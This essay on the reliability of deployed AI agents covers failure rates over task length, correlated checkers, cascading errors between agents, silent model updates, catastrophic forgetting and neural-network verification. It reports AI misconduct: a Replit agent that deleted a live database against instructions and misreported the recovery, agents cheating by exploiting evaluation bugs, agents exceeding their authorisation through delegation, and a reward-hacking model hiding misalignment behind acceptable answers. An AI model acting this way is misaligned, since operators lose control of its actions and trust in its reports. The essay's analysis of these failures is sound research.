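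Running each task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. In the example, the agent succeeds in both runs of a one-hour task 53% of the time, since (0.9² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.53. This equals its success rate on two-hour tasks, as it always does when the failure rate is constant within each task. If the failure rate rose during a task, the agent would succeed in both one-hour runs more often than in one two-hour task.

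When Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs, the results for five leading models in the older release suggested a failure rate that does not simply stay constant or fall. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this, because they don't include the same task at several lengths.

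*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising failure rate, and advises companies to plan for less success than a constant rate would predict. Its projections are puzzling, though. From an average reliability of 61% per step, it projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. Multiplying 61% across 8 steps gives only 2%, and the slow decline in its projections implies that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer.

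The timing of an agent's failures affects where an operator should place her checks. If most failures begin early, she should review the plan before the agent starts. If the risk rises as the task goes on, she should review the later actions or divide the task into shorter ones.

The choice of curve also affects estimates for high reliability, which many uses require. If Mythos's 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. A curve of METR's type through the two Mythos figures gives about 4 minutes, and one of Hamilton's type gives about 2. These are extrapolations, but they differ enough to show that the 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that must succeed 99 times in 100.

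### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, explains some of the reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra says that the task set contains few very long tasks, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would need for them. Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

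The tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents and very few tasks that punish mistakes heavily. The last difference matters for autonomy because an agent can score well by trying things until something works, which would be risky on a live database.

Later evaluations have run into other difficulties. In June 2026, METR's (2026) result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with that setup. Pan and colleagues count reaching the goal by unacceptable means as a failure, and by that definition runs that involve cheating fail even when the final answer is right. In September, METR (2026) based its capability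 testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI's results on its own research work are less favorable. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses similar data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle.

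The comparison is imperfect because the models and tasks differ. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

These figures don't fit a single constant failure rate either. If one treats the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a 46% success rate on the first predicts 0.46² = 21% on the second, but the agents succeeded on 35%. As in Zhao's argument, this could mean that the risk of failure falls during a task, or that the longer tasks people give agents are easier relative to their length.

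### Checkers that miss the same errors

If no person reviews an agent's work, an operator may use other programs to check it. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would all miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, so 1 in every 1,000 errors would get through.

Three checkers catch fewer errors together if they share a weakness. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, and 30% of those misses have a common cause that makes all three miss the same error. The rest are independent. The common cause accounts for 0.3 × 10% = 3% of errors. All three independently miss only 0.07³ ≈ 0.03%, so together they miss about 3%, or 300 errors in 10,000. Adding more checkers with the same weakness can't reduce this below 3%, but replacing one with a checker that doesn't share the weakness could.

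Language models seem to share many weaknesses. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Kim and others. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. A majority vote can therefore make a shared error look like a confident answer. The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so it can't replace the 30% in the calculation above.

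Pan and colleagues report that, in experiments, agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. They conclude that engineers shouldn't multiply the reliabilities of components without evidence that the failures are independent. Engineers can instead run the components together on the same cases and count how often they all fail.

Discussion can lead agents to agree even when their first answers differed. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues describe how agents in a group shift towards the majority position even when it is wrong. They suggest that each agent give its own answer before seeing the others'.

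### Errors that pass from agent to agent

Companies often divide a task among several agents, with one planning, another carrying out the plan and a third criticising the result. In an experiment by Barrak with this arrangement, cited by Reid and colleagues, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of the earlier errors. Such a chain provides much less protection than you would expect from its number of stages. If each of four later agents corrected 10% of the errors it received, about 66% of the original errors would remain.

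An error can also become more convincing as it passes between agents. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist, and each agent spent more than eight hours on it before a person stopped them. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading.

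Delegation between agents can also weaken the limits on what they may do. In experiments described by Pan and colleagues, agents in some hierarchies violated their authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more of their tasks. An agent without permission to delete records might ask one that has permission, and the second agent might treat the request as approved. In such cases, a longer chain would score higher on a test that counted only completed tasks.

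Xing and Lin extend the idea of a cascade to the whole system, from hardware and software up to the agents. They expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the example of the maintenance assistant's outdated procedure is consistent with it.

### Agents that belong to someone else

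A company that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from a shared platform, where several organisations' agents follow agreed rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A company may move from one setting to another without realising it. If an airline builds a booking agent to deal with passengers and a passenger sends her own agent, the airline now controls only part of the system.

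The airline can't test its system against every agent that passengers might send, which is a form of openness. Some of those agents may try to deceive it. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which language-model agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play. In other experiments, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Games and staged debates are very different from commerce, so these results don't predict losses in real transactions.

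An agent could check an unfamiliar agent's reputation before dealing with it, but the reviews may also share a cause, because a hundred favourable reviews from a hundred agents may come from one person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort these failures into four levels and find examples at every level in the 2026 evaluations. The Replit deletion, which they don't discuss, can also be traced through all four levels.

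| Level | What fails | In the Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, its data or other software produces a wrong result | The model wrote a destructive command, and later a false message about recovery |
| Operational loop | The agent's cycle of planning, acting and checking lacks a working check or stopping rule | The command ran without a pause for confirmation |
| Conduct | The agent's actions go beyond what it may do, or breach honesty, privacy or safety requirements | The deletion broke an explicit instruction to make no changes without permission |
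| Network and governance | The arrangement of agents, permissions and oversight lets failures through | The platform gave a development agent access to the live database |

An agent's operational loop is easy to confuse with its conduct. If an agent retries a failed search a thousand times, the fault is in its loop, even if it had permission for every search. Deleting records it had no permission to touch is a fault in its conduct, even if it carefully checked its work first.

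A more accurate model would write fewer destructive commands, but an unattended agent would still carry out the ones it did write. A confirmation step would stop some of them if the person confirming them read them carefully. Replit made a repair at the fourth level by separating the databases, which didn't depend on the model or the user getting anything right. With the databases separated, the same command would have deleted only development data.

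## Knowledge evolution: systems and facts that change after testing

Replit changed its system when it separated its databases, so its earlier tests no longer showed what a destructive command would do. The sixth premise of the numbered argument was that evidence stops applying in this way whenever the system or the facts change. How much of the evidence stops applying depends on what changed.

### Three kinds of change

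The world can change while the model stays fixed. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers from what it learned in training and gets 950 of 1,000 test questions right. A manufacturer then revises its manuals, which changes the right answer to 60 of the questions (a concept shift). If the assistant had 57 of those 60 right and still gives its old answers, its score drops to 893, or 89.3%. The airline can find the new score without rerunning the test by grading the stored answers against the new manuals.

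The provider can also change the model, its standing instructions or its tools. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the AI company DeepSeek served ten documented releases over 19 months under one name, "deepseek-chat". After a change like this, the stored answers come from a system that customers no longer use, so the airline has to run the whole test again.

Finally, the system can change itself through memory or further training. Suppose a technician mentions that she ignores a certain sensor on cold mornings, and the assistant saves this as general advice. If an airline starts with identical copies at 20 airports and each copy saves notes from its own conversations, the airline soon has 20 different systems. A test of one is then weak evidence about the others. The test can also change the system if the assistant saves notes on the test questions.

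### Ways to keep knowledge current

An airline can't avoid the problem by changing nothing, because, as Yue and Ali point out, models start to go out of date soon after they are created.

The most thorough remedy is retraining, in which developers build a new model from newer data. This is expensive, and the new model still lacks facts that changed after the data was collected. It may also differ from the old model in unintended ways, so it needs a full set of tests.

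With retrieval, the operator leaves the model unchanged and updates a store of documents that the software searches for each request. *DYNA* (2026) uses a store of linked facts this way and argues that a model whose parameters never change cannot forget. The system's answers can still get worse. If the operator adds a new manual without removing the old one, the search may return either, which could explain the assistant's outdated procedure. Pan and colleagues also warn of stores that never discard old entries or resolve conflicts between them, and of attackers who plant false ones. They think that changing the documents also calls for new tests.

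Developers can also edit a single fact by calculating a small change to the parameters that makes the model give a new answer. They then need to check that the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded, that unrelated answers stay the same, and that anything that follows from the new fact has changed too. The last check tends to be the hardest to pass. After an edit to a bolt's tightening torque, for example, the model might give the new value when a technician asks for it but use the old one when it writes out the whole procedure. The risk of side effects also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 0.1% chance of spoiling an answer the airline relies on, 1,000 edits would have a 63% chance of spoiling at least one.

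In continual learning, developers keep training the same model on new data as it arrives. Yue and Ali note that most of these methods need information about the new conditions in advance, which operators in an open environment often lack. Training on new data can also erase what the model learned earlier.

### Catastrophic forgetting

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes catastrophic forgetting as the abrupt loss of what a network learned on task A when it learns task B. Both tasks use the same parameters, and training on B changes them to minimize error on B, with nothing to keep them at values that work for A.

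Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents this, but the store of old examples grows with every task. A company that adapts another company's model often can't get the original training data.

Developers therefore face a trade-off between stability, which means keeping old abilities, and plasticity, which means being able to learn new ones. A frozen model is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, makes some parameters harder to move than others. While the network learns B, it minimises

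L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here, L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much parameter i matters to A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for parameters that matter more to A.

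To calculate Fᵢ, the developer measures how fast the log-probability of each possible answer changes as parameter i changes. She squares these rates, averages them over the answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, and then averages the results over the old examples.

The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for A and B are independent, then log p(θ|A, B) = log p(B|θ) + log p(θ|A) − log p(B|A), and the last term doesn't depend on θ. Everything the network learned from A is in p(θ|A), which is too complex to calculate exactly. EWC replaces it with a bell curve that is centred on the old parameters and narrow for parameters with large Fᵢ. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance plus a constant, which gives the penalty.

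For example, suppose a network has two parameters, both 0 after task A, with F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. Task B is solved when they add up to 2, and its error is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)². Changing the parameters adds about ½(10θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²) to the error on A. The table compares three ways of learning B, with λ = 1.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Error added on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
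| Equal penalty on both (F = 5.05) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC | 0.02 | 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

EWC learns B almost entirely through the parameter that A hardly uses. If λ is 100 instead, A is almost unaffected, but the error on B falls only from 2 to 1.65. EWC makes the trade-off less severe, but the developer still has to choose λ. If both tasks depended heavily on the same parameters, no value of λ would work well.

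Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits, where each task shuffled the pixels differently. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on all parameters left too little capacity for new tasks, while EWC let the network learn them and still remember the earlier ones. They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn and added up its scores, capping each game's score at 1, the human level. The program learned to play several games with EWC, but without it the total stayed below 1 and the program never learned to play more than one game.

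van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, retested EWC on small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each. Over 30 runs, final accuracy averaged 69.5% without EWC and 84.9% with an exact calculation of Fᵢ. Cheaper approximations gave 83.3% to 83.8%. On an easier set of digits, the best λ for one popular shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact method, so a developer who copies λ from someone else's paper may get poor results. The network also had a separate output layer for each task and never had to work out which task an image belonged to. Users' requests rarely come with such labels.

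### How much language models forget

Recent experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how serious forgetting is. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on several tasks in sequence. Training on medical exam questions lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 32.5 percentage points. When the researchers trained only on examples that produced moderate changes to the parameters, accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

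In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), by contrast, models trained further on newer data kept their average score on 13 general tasks within 0.01 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) adapted models to German clinical text and found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests, with small gains in several cases. The type of training may explain the difference, since a narrow set of exam questions probably changes the parameters in fewer directions than a large body of text.

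Averages can also hide losses. In the time-incremental study, the largest loss on a single task was 0.06, in common-sense reasoning, where the models that learned the most new facts lost the most. Süalp (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth*, found that models gained domain knowledge over a series of training tasks while their reasoning and reading comprehension declined. To detect such losses, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) divides 12 benchmarks into nearly 100 subject areas and compares each model with its earlier version. It also corrects for guessing, because a model can guess right before training and wrong afterward without forgetting anything.

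A lower score doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier work in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, restored the lost performance. Other losses are harder to undo. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the parameters that produce tokens rarely seen in the new data. A small change to the training procedure prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings (training was unstable in the other), but correcting the same parameters afterwards recovered less than 5%. A developer who discovers the loss only in a final test may have to repeat the training.

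### Updates under an unchanged name

Customers of a large provider don't control when their model changes and may not hear about it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots handle conversations with signs of delusion, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the same interface in mid-August and early October and found dramatic changes in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that GPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The tests used a model name that OpenAI can point to a new version without notice.

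Choosing a model name that refers to a fixed version helps, but the model's behavior may still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studied a Claude model whose parameters and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, while in the later configuration it did so in all of them. One component of the bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so an overall score could have hidden the change. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the software that runs the model can change.

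Some reports of silent changes rest on weaker evidence. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure changed, but chance variation between runs could produce the same result in such a small trial.

Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a model has changed since it was tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that let a customer verify that the model it receives is the one in the published safety evaluation. Only two published a list showing which fixed version each general model name currently refers to. Six had terms of service that restrict independent benchmarking or could plausibly do so. One person scored the providers from public documents, and missing information doesn't prove that a model changed. But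 the hosting company Replicate does let a customer check that a version is identical to the one she tested, because it identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents.

### Telling a change from noise

Even a customer who can rerun her tests needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift between version t and the next:

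D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as answering, abstaining or referring the case to a person. If the old version abstains on 50 of 1,000 requests and the new one abstains on a different 50, the abstention rate is 5% both times, but D, the share of requests whose kind of outcome changed, is 10%. Someone can then inspect those 100 requests. D doesn't count a change from a right answer to a wrong one, because both are answers, so correctness has to be checked separately.

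A model that answers differently from run to run has a D above zero even without an update. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023, in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If two runs of the old version differ on 7% of requests, a D of 7% between versions is no evidence of a change. Kaplan therefore first compares two samples from the same model, which he calls a null test.

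He then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and asked them unrelated questions about seeking resources, accepting human control and complying with harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before answering, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. But when Kaplan switched off its reasoning, its behaviour also shifted steadily. An operator who tested with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money could therefore see behaviour that the tests had not revealed.

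### Agents that learn from experience

Agents that learn from their own results raise a further difficulty, because whatever scores those results also shapes the agent. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat to earn rewards in coding tasks. It then misbehaved on six other evaluations, including tests for sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Between 40% and 80% of its misaligned responses paired bad reasoning with an acceptable final answer, so a test that graded only final answers would have passed them.

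The scoring can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied self-adapting agents with GPT-4o as an evaluator. The coupling coefficient it measured averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and the dated model name were the same, and they infer a silent update to the model. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in their own software. If the researchers are right, an agent could start learning different lessons because another company updated the model that evaluates it.

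### Whether deployed systems should learn

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI systems must learn after release to be reliable. They say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that human experts have to rebuild them whenever conditions change. In their view, more training data can't solve this, because real life keeps changing and always produces new cases. They propose a system that learns from observation and from action, with a controller that decides when to use each. Their claim that deployed models learn essentially nothing applies only to the models themselves, since an AI system with memory can already change after release. The proposal is a research roadmap, so it doesn't show that such a system would be more reliable.

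In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) distinguish three kinds of AI system. Locked systems stay the same in use, updated systems receive frequent new versions under human supervision, and adaptive systems change themselves. They argue that a test result applies only to the model tested. Any later change could make performance better or worse, and only a new test can measure the effect. They conclude that nobody can test in advance how an adaptive system will develop.

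But facts can change even when a system is locked. Suppose the maintenance assistant starts at 95% accuracy and loses half a percentage point each month as manuals are revised. If the airline locks it for a year, its accuracy averages about 92%. Now suppose the assistant updates itself every month. Most updates restore its accuracy to 95%, but one in 20 goes wrong and leaves it at 75% until the next. Its accuracy then averages 94%, with a 46% chance of at least one bad month in the year. Updating therefore suits an airline that cares most about average accuracy, but not one that can't tolerate a bad month.

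### Treating each update as a repair

The airline can get most of the benefit of both by testing each update before using it. If the test caught nine in ten bad updates and the airline kept the old version whenever an update failed, the chance of such a bad month would fall from 46% to about 6%. Nessler and colleagues accept a small number of controlled updates between full assessments.

Pan and colleagues would treat every update that a system keeps like a repair to a machine, where the repaired part must qualify again before it returns to service. The operator would record the exact versions before and after the update, have an independent party test the new version, and compare the failures of the two. A person would confirm any change with serious consequences. Pan and colleagues add that a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit its evaluator.

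*RADE* suggests testing each update on a permanent set of cases, which shows what has changed, and on a fresh set with shifted conditions. The fresh set also addresses Nessler and colleagues' objection that information about a fixed test set eventually leaks into training.

Frequent updates leave little time to gather evidence about each version. If the old version failed 20 times in 10,000 tasks and the new one fails 12 times in 10,000, the difference of 8 has a standard error of about √(20 + 12) ≈ 5.7, so it could easily be chance. With 100,000 tasks each, 200 failures against 120 would be clear evidence of improvement, but a system that updates itself every 10,000 tasks would never run one version for that long.

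The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a rule of this kind for medical devices. Nessler and colleagues cited an early proposal for it. Congress gave the rule a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes as planned without a new application. Other significant changes still need the usual review.

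A plan for the disease-screening model described under openness might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still catches at least 88% of people with the disease in a fresh test. A random sample of 2,000 people from the general public would include only about 40 with the disease, so the standard error of a 90% detection rate would be nearly 5 percentage points. A good plan would therefore specify how many people with the disease the test must include.

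A plan can only cover changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If a new strain of the disease looks different in the images and the plan doesn't allow for it, the manufacturer may have to apply again, and hospitals will have only the old version until the FDA decides.

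## What testing can establish about an open system

A manufacturer that tests every update still has to decide how many cases to run and what a pass would mean. A test result lets it estimate how often one configuration fails on cases like those tested. The configuration includes the exact model version, instructions, tools, stored documents and settings. Claims about other kinds of cases or another configuration need further argument.

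### Defining the cases before sampling them

Nessler and colleagues use the example of a knife to explain why testing requires a defined set of cases. A buyer might ask how likely it is that the knife will fail to cut a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private kitchen in Europe. This question has an answer because it specifies which meals to sample. The failure rate would probably be different in a commercial kitchen.

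Nessler and colleagues ask developers to describe a procedure that could pick one random real case at a time, because nobody can write a formula for the distribution of real cases. For a medical model, the description would include the type of X-ray machine and how staff position the patients. They also want a risk analysis to set the lowest acceptable performance. They argue that calling a test set "sufficiently representative" is meaningless without random sampling.

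In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest counting trials in miles for self-driving cars and in calls to the algorithm for software.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

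(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

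At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass the test without a failure 5% of the time. If a developer tested 20 such versions, the chance that at least one would pass without a failure is 64%, so a developer who reports a test without failures should also report how many versions they tried.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of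 the number of deaths. It requires about 96 deaths (1.96/√96 = 0.2), or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, says that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or 34 years with a thousand copies running continuously.

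### How openness, common causes and updates break the calculation

The rule assumes that the trials resemble the cases that arise in use, that the trials are independent, and that the system does not change. Deployed AI systems often violate all three assumptions.

An open system can meet kinds of cases that its tests never included. Suppose these make up one in 1,000 real cases. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say that the system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 familiar cases. But it might fail on every unfamiliar one, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 101 in 100,000. Another million trials of the familiar kinds would hardly lower this figure. The operator also may not notice that conditions have left the tested range. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of dirt that slowly builds up on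 a sensor.

The second assumption, that trials are independent, fails when they share a common cause. If a car's vision software processes 30 frames a second, it makes 300,000 calls in under three hours. If all of them are correct, the rule of three seems to put the error rate below one in 100,000. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so software that recognises a lorry in one will probably recognise it in the next. If all the frames in a given minute succeed or fail together, the drive contains only about 167 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 1.8%. Even the minutes are not fully independent, because they share the same weather and roads.

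Updates violate the third. Suppose the developer of the self-driving cars releases a new version every month during the 12.5 years of testing. Each of the 150 versions then drives about 1.8 million miles. For the latest version alone, the rule gives a limit of about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, 150 times the target. The earlier miles may still be relevant if the changes were small, but the developer has to use evidence other than mileage to argue that they were. A locked system avoids this problem, although the roads still change.

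An agent can also diverge from the tested version through its own actions at run time, for example by choosing new tools or adding sub-agents after certification. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they don't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. It argues that testing could still support narrower claims, such as claims about a bounded set of missions, if the methods mature.

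### The argument that neural networks can only be tested

Engineers can sometimes avoid so many trials by proving that a system has a property. For example, a controller for two traffic lights, each red or green, has four possible states. An engineer can list every change the program allows and check that none makes both lights green at once. The proof covers every sequence of changes, however long.

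Engineers can model a conventional system as a set of states and the transitions between them, but Sifakis argues that they can't analyse a neural network's structure in a meaningful way, so they can only test it. Tests can reveal defects but can't prove that there are none. Testers also can't tell how much of the network they have covered. In ordinary software, they can check that the tests ran every line of code and took every branch, but Sifakis says that no comparable criteria exist for AI systems.

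He adds that a language model's task often has no exact definition of success. An autopilot's inputs and outputs are numbers, so a formula can specify which outputs are correct. Whether a paragraph answers a question fairly is a matter of interpretation, so even a perfect verification tool would have no formula to check the answer against.

*Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) acknowledges that a network can in theory be verified by following the input values through each layer, but says that the network's complexity is an obstacle. A research field is devoted to this problem and has had more success than the paper's argument suggests.

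### What formal verification of networks proves

A verifier tries to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a region. The simplest method follows ranges of values through the network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since z = 2x₁, it always lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that handles each layer separately computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for z.

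Suppose we want to prove that z stays below 3. This is true, but the computed range of −4 to 4 is too wide to prove it. The verifier can split the range of x₂ into four equal pieces and repeat the calculation on each. The upper limit for z is then 2.5 in every piece, which proves the property. More advanced methods keep track of how y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, so they need fewer splits.

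Barring programming and rounding errors, this method never declares a false property true, but it may run out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero when their input is negative. This means no known method solves every case quickly. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers have to choose their splits carefully.

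A yearly competition tests these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this success rate doesn't carry over to networks in general. The table gives examples of the problems.

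| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within an expected range, or moves in the right direction as the readings change |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1 on a scale of 255 |
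| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right class |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 input values change slightly |

The properties in the aircraft examples are useful in engineering, and a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no one could test one by one. Engineers can therefore prove some properties of neural networks as well as test them.

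However, many of these proofs apply only to inputs close to one example. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier with 85.37% accuracy on ordinary photographs. When α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test photographs, it proved that 60.28% kept the right label under every change of up to 2 on the scale of 255. It ran out of time on another 14.33%. The robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore between about 60% and 75%. The lower limit comes from the proofs, since attacks alone can give only an upper one. The share of next month's photographs that will be robust must again be estimated from a sample, and it could be lower if the kind of photographs changes.

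The sentence classifier has a similar limitation. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies these numbers. A user could phrase a question so that its numbers fall outside the verified region.

### Errors in the verifiers, and the limit of size

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error, and the winning tool did so once. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and they hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

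Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so a verifier's result may not hold on real hardware if the network only barely satisfies or violates the property. One remedy is to verify the software that performs the rounded calculations, but this is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the upper limit of what the best software verifiers could handle.

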